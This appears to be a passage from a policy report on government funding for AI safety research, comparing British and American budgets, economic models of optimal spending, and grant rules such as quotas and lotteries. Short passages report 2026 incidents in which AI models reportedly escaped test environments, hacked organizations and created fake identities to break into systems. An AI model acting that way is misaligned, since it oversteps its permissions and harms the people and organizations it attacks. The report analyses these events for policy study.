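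Companies could pay auditors for a lot of testing that never appears in a public budget. If each of the six companies spent $5 million a year on its auditor, the total would be $30 million, three times CAISI's limit for 2026. But an auditor under the accord checks whether a company's existing controls work. Someone still has to invent better controls and look for dangers that no company has thought to control. An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract may also hesitate to give it bad news.

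Company-paid testing has already gone wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in 2026 that their models had got out of test environments, and the incidents reportedly involved the same outside testing vendor (Ofonagoro, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, 2026). If several companies choose the same auditor, one weakness in its methods could affect them all. Public testers make mistakes too. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions during its own security tests. One agent had created fake online identities to try to get into secure systems (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches*, 2026).

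The accord can't have caused CAISI's small budget, which is years older. The administration had asked for a larger CAISI budget about five months before the signing. If officials see audits as a replacement for public testing, their next request should cut or freeze CAISI's money for tests that auditors could do, and leave basic research alone. A larger request for the same tests would count against this explanation and suggest that officials want public experts to check the auditors or to write the tests that auditors use.

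### Too few good proposals

Safety programs might be small because few people submit good safety proposals, though the evidence for this is indirect. Delaney and colleagues found that leading companies had published almost nothing on several safety topics. If university researchers neglect the same topics, a large program on them might not get enough good applications. But American researchers have published thousands of safety articles, so many people in the country could apply for funding on some safety topic.

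A funder could test whether a safety program is short of proposals or short of money by doubling its budget. If it is short of proposals, the program would have to leave money unspent or accept projects that reviewers rated poorly. If it is short of money, the extra grants would go to projects about as good as the ones it already funds.

This explanation could account for low safety spending within NSF's ordinary AI programs. It is less useful for CAISI or AISI, which spend much of their money on their own staff and tests. A shortage of qualified staff might limit them, but so might the budgets and hiring caps that politicians set.

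### Changes of government

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and its new name suggests that the Trump administration cares less about safety. The administration also wanted to cut NIST's budget by about $628 million, to $831.9 million, for fiscal year 2026 (NIST, 2025). But Congress rejected a proposed $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

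The institute's own budget barely changed. Araujo and colleagues put it at $10 million for 2024–25, and Congress allowed up to $10 million for 2026. Trump then asked for $28 million. If the change of president had caused the low budget, the budget should have been higher under Biden.

In Britain, a Conservative government founded the institute in 2023, and a Labour government gave it £240 million in 2025. The larger budget is consistent with a new government spending more, but it may also reflect the institute's results or the rapid progress of AI. The October 2026 money also came under Labour, although Koopman notes that a new chancellor, John Healey, was presenting his first autumn Budget.

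This explanation predicts that safety budgets will change sharply soon after a new government takes office and stay fairly steady in between. Other agencies' budgets would be a useful check, because a new government that cuts every science program by 20% hasn't singled out AI safety.

### Responding to incidents

A frightening accident can persuade ministers to spend money that researchers have requested for years. Several occurred in the months before Britain's October package. OpenAI disclosed testing incidents in late July 2026, and a week later Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organizations (ABC News, 2026). AISI's disclosure followed in early August. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September the two companies and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

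Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the British funding to the testing incidents, which it says are putting pressure on governments. The link is based on timing. HM Treasury says it is funding AISI to keep Britain at the forefront of understanding what AI can do and what risks it brings.

If the incidents caused the spending, most of the new money should go to the problems they exposed. The new unit for AI systems that escape their controls fits this explanation very well, and AISI's increase fits it fairly well. But the largest item in the package was for biosecurity, and AI agents breaking into computer systems do little to explain a lab that detects pathogens. The incidents may have made ministers more willing to spend on AI risks in general, or officials may have planned much of the package before the summer.

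Planning documents from before July would help distinguish these possibilities. If they already included an increase of the same size for AISI, the incidents didn't cause it.

### What fits Britain and the United States

Britain's budget was already larger than America's in 2024, but the gap was probably smaller than it was in 2025. Araujo and colleagues list £100 million for the British institute until 2030. Spread over seven years, that is about £14 million a year, not quite twice the American figure. If the institute planned to spend the money in three years, it had about £33 million a year, four to five times the American figure. Under the 2025 settlement, AISI's average annual budget was eight times CAISI's limit. CAISI's budget hadn't fallen, so the main question is why Britain's grew.

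| Explanation | Why Britain was already spending far more in 2025 | Why Britain added money after the 2026 incidents and the US announced an accord |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers favor track records | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Politicians favor track records | Fits in part, since AISI had more to show | Fits in part |
| Competition between countries | Could fit, if Britain wants to specialize in testing | Could fit |
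| Companies should pay | Unclear, as the best evidence is from 2026 | Fits well |
| Too few good proposals | Fits badly | Fits badly |
| Changes of government | Fits Britain but not the US | Fits in part |
| Response to incidents | Doesn't fit, as the incidents came later | Fits the timing, but not the choice of response |

A combination of causes seems most likely. Britain built a strong institute early, a new government expanded it, and the 2026 incidents gave ministers a reason to add more funding. The Trump administration faced many of the same incidents and asked companies to check themselves. Basu calls the accord a formal choice of industry self-regulation in response to AI safety failures. On this account, beliefs about who should pay for testing explain more of the difference between the two countries' responses in 2026 than any rule for choosing grants does.

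But with only two countries to compare and seven explanations, several explanations will always fit. Britain and the United States also differ in ways the table leaves out. A British chancellor can announce new spending in one speech, whereas Congress was still arguing over its 2027 budget in December, so an American increase could just be late. The two countries' decisions are also not independent. AISI tests models made by American companies, so American officials may see less need to pay for similar tests at home.

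Adding countries would be of limited help because the available figures are hard to compare. Araujo and colleagues list seven jurisdictions with similar institutions, but the amounts for Japan and France were unclear. The €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office and $37 million for Singapore's center were setup money, and the AI Office is also a regulator. Following each institution's yearly budget before and after the summer of 2026 would be better. If budgets rose mainly in countries without large AI developers, that would support the idea that other governments left the cost to their companies.

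### A study of one funder

It is easier to study whether reviewers' preferences reduce safety research, because a single funder makes hundreds of similar decisions. The best case to study would be a funder that changed how much track record counts toward an applicant's score. Researchers would need every application from a few years before and after the change, including the rejected ones, with separate scores for the applicant and the proposal. People who didn't know the results would label each proposal as safety research, capability research or both.

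With the separate scores, researchers could recalculate who would have won under different weights. Suppose a safety team scores 4 for track record and 8 for its proposal, while a capability team scores 7 and 6. If track record counts for 70%, the capability team wins by 6.7 to 5.2. If it counts for 30%, the safety team wins by 6.8 to 6.3. Repeating this for every application would show how many safety projects lost because of the weighting.

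Recalculation can't show who would have applied under different rules, so the study should compare submissions and success rates. In this invented example, the funder lowers the weight on track record and makes 190 grants both before and after the change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety applications | 100 | 150 |
| Safety success rate | 10% | 14% |
| Safety grants | 10 | 21 |
| Capability applications | 900 | 900 |
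| Capability success rate | 20% | 18.8% |
| Capability grants | 180 | 169 |

Safety gains 11 grants. The higher success rate would have added only 4 with the original 100 applications, and the other 7 come from people who hadn't applied before. A study of success rates alone would miss most of the effect and could even get its direction wrong. For example, if 200 safety teams had applied and 9% had succeeded, the success rate would have fallen while the number of grants rose to 18.

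An outside event could also produce these numbers. If the rule had changed in August 2026, news of the testing incidents might have brought in more safety applications and made reviewers more sympathetic. To allow for this, researchers could compare the program with a similar AI program at the same funder that kept its old weights. If safety proposals did equally well there, the new rule probably wasn't responsible. Capability proposals in the same program are a poor comparison group because the number of grants is fixed, so they lose whatever grants safety proposals gain.

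Reviewers might also get around the new rule by scoring famous applicants' proposals higher. They probably did if proposal scores followed track records more closely after the change than before. Some applicants may relabel ordinary AI projects as safety research, so whoever labels the proposals should read the research plan and ignore the title.

Sample size is a harder problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 14%, the study would need roughly 1,000 safety applications before the change and another 1,000 after it. Few AI programs are that large, so researchers might have to combine several years or several funders.

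Comparing applicants just above and below a cutoff shows how winning a grant affects someone's career. It wouldn't replace this study, which is about who would win under another rule. The comparison could still help in studying displacement, by showing whether safety researchers who narrowly lost found other money, moved to capability work or left research.

Public award databases aren't enough for this, because they generally list only the winners. Funders do share fuller records with researchers. Six shared theirs with Traag and colleagues, who didn't use the data to compare research topics. NHMRC has the right kind of scores because it rates track record separately, but it is a medical funder and probably receives few proposals on advanced AI. A funder that can't release confidential applications could run the analysis itself and publish only how many safety and capability proposals it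 received and funded each year, with their average scores.

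## How much safety research governments should fund

A study like that could show how many safety projects a funder loses by rewarding track records, but not whether those projects would have been worth the money. We need some idea of how much funding safety research should get before we can call it underfunded.

The usual rule in economics is to keep spending until the benefit to society of another dollar falls to what that dollar costs. Suppose that once a country has spent $*x* million on safety research, the next dollar brings benefits worth 100/*x* dollars. The next dollar then brings $2 at $50 million, $1 at $100 million, and 50 cents at $200 million, so the right budget is $100 million. A $200 million program might still be worth having, but its second $100 million would do more good elsewhere.

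By this rule, even a serious risk doesn't prove that a budget is too small, because the next project funded may barely reduce that risk.

### Why companies stop early

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the same rule to precautions against accidents. Companies tend to take too few precautions because, like the makers of public benchmarks, they receive only part of the benefit. If an AI company in the example gets 20% of the benefits of its safety research, its next dollar returns 20/*x* dollars, so it stops spending at $20 million. The other 80%, which economists call spillovers, goes to rivals who copy its methods and to members of the public who avoid accidents.

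A government can't close the gap just by adding $80 million, because the company would then have a reason to cut its own spending. With $100 million going into the same research, the company's last dollar would earn it only 20 cents.

Like Kraprayoon, Trout expects companies to fix failures that hurt their business, such as chatbots that invent facts. But preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, and a start-up under pressure to grow may not look that far ahead. Exploratory research also has large upfront costs.

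As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% said that safety research should have more priority. This is suggestive, but the respondents may not have compared the benefit of an additional dollar of funding with its cost.

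Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes addressing spillovers by making AI developers buy insurance against catastrophes. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would have a reason to pay for research that helps all of them. Trout still considers public grants essential.

Governments also have a spillover problem. If Britain gets 5% of the worldwide benefit of a £1 million project, it gains by paying for the project alone only if that benefit exceeds £20 million.

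### Putting a price on survival

The most direct attempt to calculate the right amount is by Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* In this model, people face a one-time risk that AI kills everyone at the end of the next decade. They can give up some consumption now to make that less likely. They should keep doing so until

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) *βV*.

The left side is the value of the last dollar of consumption, *c*. On the right, −*δ*′(*x*) is how much another dollar of spending, *x*, lowers the probability of extinction, and *βV* is the value of the future that people would lose, discounted because it comes later. Jones rewrites this as

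*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*,

where *s* is the share of income to spend, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of an average American's consumption. With a 1% risk and a cautious 0.01 for *η*, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income.

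Jones's full model also assumes that no amount of spending could remove more than half of the 1% risk, and that spending an entire year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations.

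Jones's own figures make that result hard to accept. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

If we count the cost in all ten years, the first dollar spent against a 1% risk returns only about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. The same spending shares then apply to risks ten times as high. The table shows the best yearly spending as a percentage of GDP, recalculated from Jones's equations. The last four columns differ in how much of the removable risk would be eliminated by spending a full year's GDP.

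| Risk, as Jones counts costs | Risk, counting all ten years of cost | 10% eliminated | 20% eliminated | 50% eliminated | 80% eliminated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 1% | 10% | 0 | 7 | 16 | 13 |
| 2% | 20% | 8 | 22 | 23 | 16 |

A higher risk never lowers the amount governments should spend on safety research. As that spending becomes more effective, the best amount rises at first, because the research becomes worth funding, but it can later fall, because less money is needed to achieve the same result.

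The corrected model still supports very large spending if the risk is as high as many AI researchers estimate. In a survey that Jones cites, their median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 50% effectiveness, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. But nobody has measured either the risk or the effectiveness, and Bengio and colleagues warn that evidence about AI's risks emerges more slowly than the systems improve.

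Counting future generations would strengthen the case for spending. Jones also tries a version that values one future generation as large as today's population, which triples the value of survival and would lower the 2.4% threshold to about 0.8%. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without counting future generations.

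### Nothing, or hundreds of billions

The model is little help in choosing between a budget of $50 million and one of $500 million. Jones ran it 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend was zero in 33% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65%. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $290 billion a year, almost 90 times what CSIS says the government spends on all non-defense AI research. Every real safety budget is between zero and 1% of GDP, but the best amount was in that range in only about 2% of the runs.

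This happens because, in the full model, the first $100 million is hardly more useful than the next $100 billion. In the shorter formula, with its fixed *η*, the first dollars are by far the most useful. When it also counts all ten years of cost, it gives 0.18% of GDP, or about $50 billion a year, for the same 1% risk at which the full model gives nothing. So people who agree about the danger can still disagree about the budget, depending on how many cheap and useful projects they think are still unfunded.

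In both versions, the spending could fund guarding data centers or stockpiling vaccines as well as research, so only part of the total would belong in a research budget.

### What $10 million could achieve

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers about much smaller sums. It divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 people, most of whom had written important papers in them, to rate the areas they knew. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or for nonprofits.

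Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings. The first five rows below are the top five areas, and the last three are important areas for which $10 million seemed too little.

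| Area | Importance | Tractability | People rating it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
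| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Securing the supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
| Running models in isolated, protected computing environments | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |

Thirteen areas averaged at least 4 on both questions. The published list of promising areas has 15, but two of them averaged below 4 on tractability. Giving each of the 13 an extra $10 million over two years would cost $65 million a year, a little more than Congress requires NIST to spend on AI. This is probably the best available indication of how much more money the field could use soon, and it is a tiny fraction of 1% of GDP.

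The survey ratings give only a hint of how much governments should spend, because some averages come from three people, who may have been rating their own specialty. Several of the 13 areas would also need the same researchers, so funding all of them at once might achieve less than the separate ratings suggest. The areas rated too hard for $10 million may deserve far more, and the survey left out research on policy and institutions. The ratings also can't show whether $10 million of progress is worth $10 million, because a respondent could strongly agree with both survey statements about an area where the extra money would solve 1% of the problem.

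### Can the field absorb more money?

The most practical objection to a large increase is that the field may be unable to absorb the money. O'Brien and colleagues themselves list a shortage of skilled researchers as one of the things holding the field back. A funder that tripled its budget might get weaker projects and higher salaries instead of much more research.

Some of that shortage may come from a lack of money. Of the 31 respondents who favored work on anticipating dangerous abilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. Five people isn't many, but they volunteered the answer. All but one of the 53 respondents also rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, which they would have been less likely to do if they thought the field was full.

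Capacity also grows with funding. Suppose a field has 100 experienced researchers, and each can train one newcomer every two years. It could reach 200 people in two years and 400 in four. Trying to fund 400 researchers immediately would waste a lot of money, but without any grants the field might never reach 400. The objection is therefore stronger against a sudden increase than against a steady one. It is weaker still against spending on things other than people, such as access to computers and the best models.

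### What companies and charities already spend

Critics of public spending can also point out that companies already do safety research, with better access to their own models. The largest sums for this research are probably private. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the company's own estimate for the week of July 13–20, 2026. Gan, an economist whose model of computing power is discussed below, notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels.

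Turning that percentage into dollars takes some guesswork. Epoch AI, a research group, cites reporting that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. If 6% of a sum that size went to safety, it would come to about $250 million a year, roughly three times AISI's average budget before its October 2026 increase. By mid-2026, Anthropic was spending $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter, and at least 73% of its computing costs that half-year went to something other than serving paying customers. If that share was all research, 6% of it would be about $240 million a quarter.

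The second figure is probably too high for computing, because some of the computing served free users and the company's own staff. But neither figure includes researchers' pay. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so 6% of the computing could represent a much larger share of the effort.

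Figures for charities are less reliable. According to EA Crux Project, a wiki of uncertain reliability, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given about $336 million for AI safety since 2011, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given more than $150 million over his lifetime. The wiki lists the $336 million as 12% of the couple's giving, but it also lists their total giving as more than $4 billion, which would make the share about 8%. Annual spending is easier to judge from single programs. O'Brien and colleagues mention a 2025 call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, the couple's main grantmaking organization, that was intended to distribute $40 million across 21 research areas. Philanthropy as a whole may therefore provide around $100 million a year, but that is a guess.

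This private money lowers the value of the next public dollar wherever both pay for the same work. In the example where the best total is $100 million, a government would need to add only $40 million if companies and charities reliably spent $60 million on the right projects. But companies choose projects that suit them, and Delaney and colleagues found that this left some topics almost untouched. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can also have a reason to understate its model's capabilities if a more capable model would face stricter rules, so its own tests can't fully replace independent ones.

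Better access is an advantage for companies, but they can share it. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If other companies do the same, public evaluators will get more out of each dollar.

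### Where the extra resources should come from

So far, this report has treated the cost of safety research as money, and that cost depends on what else the money could have paid for. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to computing power. A leading AI company divides its computers among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator wants more of them to go to safety. The extra computers must come from either customers or capability research.

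In Gan's main scenario, a company spends half of its computing on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. In 18 months it builds AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of losing control of it along the way. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's example. If the regulator accepts an 11.5% loss in customer services over those months, safety's share can rise to about 15%, and the risk falls to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the risk to 51%, because early discoveries give protection for the rest of the period.

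Taking computers from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new danger arrives. But it delays the end of the 18 months, when customers could start using the computers that research no longer needs. In Gan's main scenario, taking computers from capability research gives up less than taking them from customers, unless customers could use more than about 64% of all computing power when the 18 months end.

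If the regulator lets customers lose 34.5% of their services instead of 11.5%, capability research becomes the better source of computing regardless of what customers could use later, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last. It also becomes the better source if it starts with more than about 64% of the computing. Gan suggests that Anthropic slow its capability research because it may have passed that level in 2026. However, the 73% figure from Anthropic's accounts includes free users and internal use. All the results depend on assumed risks and on how much customers value the service.

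Gan's regulator can tell a leading company how to use its computers, but a government dividing up research grants has less influence. Taking $10 million from a university project on materials wouldn't slow the development of the most advanced AI systems, so it wouldn't give safety researchers any extra time. Money for safety could equally come from outside the research budget, so supporting a larger safety budget doesn't necessarily mean supporting less capability research.

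### When safety research speeds up AI

Some safety research might make things worse by helping developers build stronger models sooner. One respondent to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues had this worry about the top-rated area, predicting which abilities will appear as models grow. Someone who can make these predictions can warn the public, but can also tell a company which model to build next.

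In Gan's scenario, each month of ordinary safety research lowers all later danger by about 8%. If a project made every later model arrive a month sooner, safety researchers would lose one month of that progress, so the project itself would have to lower the danger by roughly 8% to break even. This rough estimate ignores that people would also spend less time exposed to each model.

But such a project can help if a regulator also controls the pace of development. Gan finds that when safety work also advances capability, customers lose less, so the regulator can choose more safety research. The regulator has to know about the overlap to take advantage of it. Among the simple rules Gan tested, one chosen without that knowledge left the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Not knowing how productive safety research was made much less difference.

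Grantmakers don't control the pace of AI development, so they have more reason to be careful about which topics they fund. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is less useful for building more capable models than a new training method is. Four of the survey's top five areas are testing or monitoring, so a funder that avoided work likely to speed up AI would still have plenty to support.

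## Funding rules that protect work without a track record

A funder that wants more testing and monitoring of AI can reserve money for it, as Britain does for AISI and the United States does for CAISI. A safety team with only a pilot study then no longer has to compete with a team that has built a record-breaking model, so capability research can't take the reserved money even if reviewers strongly favor track records.

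Reserving money for safety research may increase its total funding by less than the reserved sum, though. Reviewers in an agency's general AI program may start rejecting safety proposals because those teams now have their own program, just as a foundation may withdraw once public money arrives. Publishing how much both programs spend on safety would show whether this is happening.

The choice between funding an institute and funding a call for proposals also matters. An institute can offer steady jobs, which suit work like maintaining secret test questions, but it does little for an outsider with a new idea. A call is open to outsiders, and Myers's study of medical scientists suggests that it can also draw established researchers into a neglected topic if it pays enough.

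### A third of the budget

A legislature can reserve a percentage of AI funding for safety research, rather than a fixed sum, so that safety funding grows whenever AI funding does. This protects safety research from displacement and sets a standard for how much is enough.

In the best-known proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. IDAIS (2023), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, asked AI developers to spend the same share and governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research "in at least the same proportion". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* asks government funders to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

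Bengio and colleagues argue that the risks are serious, that building bigger models won't solve the main safety problems, and that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. These are reasons to spend more on safety, but they don't show why its share of the budget should be a third rather than a tenth or a half. They call a third "comparable" to capability funding, although it would be only half as much if all the rest of the budget went to capability research.

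A third of CSIS's $3.3 billion figure for American non-defense AI research would be $1.1 billion a year, about eight times the rough estimate of $141 million for NIST and NSF together. The share could start at 5% and rise over a decade, since the field could absorb a steady increase better than a sudden one.

### What the genome project's 5% bought

The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, is the closest precedent. James Watson, its first director at NIH, announced in 1988 that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's effects on society. This became the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) program. The program's share of the NIH genome center's budget started at 3% and reached 5% in 1991 (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). The Department of Energy, the other main American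 agency in the project, gave 3%.

Congress made 5% the legal minimum at NIH in 1993. *42 U.S.C. § 285s. Purpose of Institute* (1993) lets the director ignore the minimum for a year by certifying to Congress that too few proposals meet the required standards. This avoids wasting money on weak projects, but a director who dislikes the program could use it as an excuse to spend less than 5%.

The program's budget rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) and Dolan and colleagues. Its supporters didn't have to argue for its size every year. But from 2018 to 2021 its share of the genome institute's outside research budget stayed between 5.1% and 5.4%, so the legal minimum seems to have also acted as a maximum. Other countries chose similar shares. The Dutch government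 reserved 4% of a €189 million genomics budget in 2001, and some Norwegian programs reserve 2 to 5%, so reserving a third would far exceed all of these shares.

According to *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The ELSI Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014), the program had awarded nearly $317 million to more than 480 projects by 2014. It built a field almost from nothing and still trains newcomers, who received about $4 million from it in 2020. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with helping to bring about the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, better consent forms and rules for sharing genetic data. However, Benowitz worked for the institute that runs the program, and staff of a center the program funds helped write the 2022 history. Some of these changes might also have happened without the program.

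It had much less influence over the genome project itself. In 1996 Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioral genetics. Lori Andrews, who chaired the program's working group, resigned and accused the genome center of interfering. After an outside review, the rest of the group resigned too, and the advisory groups that followed had a narrower role. Dolan and colleagues also offer a kinder interpretation, which is that the group's policy work moved to other committees. However, they consider few of those committees truly independent of NIH.

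Watson may never have wanted the program to have much influence. Andrews reported that Watson said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". He also said of the program, "It kept us from being attacked", according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that the program did too little to steer the research and couldn't be independent while it was part of the project. His criticism appears in *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*.

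An AI safety program could have the same problem if the head of a capability program controlled its budget. Putting it in a separate agency would be safer, or at least giving it a director whom the capability program can't overrule. Technical safety research may influence capability teams more easily than ethics research did, because a method that makes a model more reliable is useful to the people building it, although a test result that delays their model is less welcome.

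### Relabeling to meet a quota

The easiest way to meet a quota for safety research is to relabel existing projects. The European Union promised to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and the European Commission reported that it had met the target by spending €216 billion. The European Court of Auditors concluded in *EU budget's contribution to climate action overstated* (2022) that the EU had missed it. About €72 billion of the spending shouldn't have counted, which left a share of 13%, according to Science|Business. Most of the error was in farm spending, but the auditors also found inconsistent labels in the EU's main research program. They had warned in *EU climate action* (2020) that such targets help only if officials track the money reliably.

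AI safety would be at least as easy to relabel. The invented agency that spent 3% of its AI budget on safety under a narrow definition spent 31% under a broad one, so it could nearly meet the one-third target by switching definitions, without changing any projects. It could defend much of that choice by citing Bengio and colleagues, whose list of safety problems includes bias and defenses against AI-enabled threats.

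Other projects are on the border between safety and capability research, even if everyone is honest. MT-Bench, a common test of how well chatbots satisfy human preferences, counts as a test of alignment. In *Safetywashing*, models' scores on it had a correlation of 0.79 with their general capability, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 between capability tests. A quota that counted projects to raise MT-Bench scores would therefore pay for a lot of capability research.

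*Safetywashing* also reports that it is hard to predict which safety tests will correlate with capability, so it recommends that the makers of new benchmarks report the correlation. Funders could ask applicants for the same figure, but someone would still have to read the proposal, because a low correlation doesn't make a test useful. Outside auditors could check a random tenth of a funder's safety awards each year and publish how many deserved the safety label.

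### Drawing lots among good proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners from the rest. A famous applicant who passes the first stage has no advantage in the draw, which addresses the claim that funders reward demonstrated capacity. The European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council have used versions of the partial lottery, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

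Supporters such as Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argue that reviewers can recognize good proposals but can't rank them accurately. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian study that estimated how funding decisions would have changed with different reviewers. Of the 620 funded grants, 59% would sometimes have been rejected. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have been funded every time.

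In a simple lottery, an outstanding proposal can lose to one that barely passed. The Swiss National Science Foundation avoids this by drawing lots only among proposals whose scores are too close to separate. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) explains that the foundation chose its statistical margin to keep these groups small, because lotteries are controversial.

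Two funders that use lotteries have reported how their applicants and winners changed. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) covers its small grants in the humanities and social sciences. Since 2022, the Academy has awarded these by lottery among applications above a quality threshold. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) compares 2022 and 2024 figures from a German foundation that funds new ideas in higher education. The foundation draws lots first, and only the winners write full proposals for reviewers.

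| Funder and group | Applicants before | Applicants after | Awards before | Awards after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| British Academy, Asian or Asian British | 13% | 19% | 11% | 17% |
| British Academy, Black or Black British | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| German foundation, women | 40.8% | 45.1% | 38.0% | 47.4% |

At the British Academy, most of the change came from who applied. If Asian and Asian British researchers had kept their old success rate relative to everyone else, the rise in applications alone would have lifted their share of awards from 11% to about 16%. This fits Traag and colleagues' finding that past winners get ahead mostly by applying more often. A lottery may help newcomers mainly by convincing them that applying is worthwhile.

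A lottery can also attract more applicants than the funder can support. The British Academy received about 600 applications a round before its lottery and more than 1,100 in the latest round, of which around 60% pass the quality threshold. The Academy doesn't yet know whether the winners do better or worse research, which is one reason it extended the trial to 2028.

The German results are harder to interpret because the foundation had previously reviewed proposals on a first-come, first-served basis, which may have favored people who had time to write quickly. The evidence of savings is more convincing. In 2024 more than 6,000 people sent in a short outline, the foundation drew 500 of them by lottery, and reviewers chose 152 projects. An outline took the applicant about 6 hours, compared with 39 for a full proposal. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost €4.2 million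 in people's time, 68% less than if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. A new safety team could spare the time to enter such a lottery, but if it was drawn, reviewers could still hold its short record against it.

None of these funders has reported whether a lottery changes which topics win. Suppose 100 AI proposals pass the first stage, 10 of them are about safety, and the funder can support 30. A lottery would fund three safety proposals on average, which is more than reviewers' ranking would have funded if it had picked only one, but fewer if it had picked four. If reviewers reject most safety proposals at the first stage, a lottery afterward does almost nothing for the field.

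Applicants' opinions of lotteries depend partly on how they fared. In a New Zealand survey, 78% of winners found random selection acceptable, compared with 44% of those the panel had turned down, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*.

### Hiding the applicant's name

The same survey found more agreement on hiding applicants' identities from reviewers, which 89% supported. One applicant liked that it "allows the ideas to shine and not the track record of the researchers".

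The largest experiment on hiding applicants' identities tested race rather than track record. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) had new reviewers score 1,200 real NIH applications, 400 from Black scientists and 800 from white scientists. Each application was scored with and without the applicant's name and institution. White scientists scored better than Black scientists with similar applications. Hiding identities cut the gap from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations, but the change was not statistically significant in the main planned test.

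When applicants' identities were hidden, the gap between white and Black scientists' scores narrowed because white scientists' scores got worse, while Black scientists' stayed the same. White applicants may have been benefiting from their reputations or their universities' names, in which case hiding names could also reduce the advantage of a famous AI lab. But scientists had written these applications expecting reviewers to know who they were, and removing that information may have weakened some of the best-written ones.

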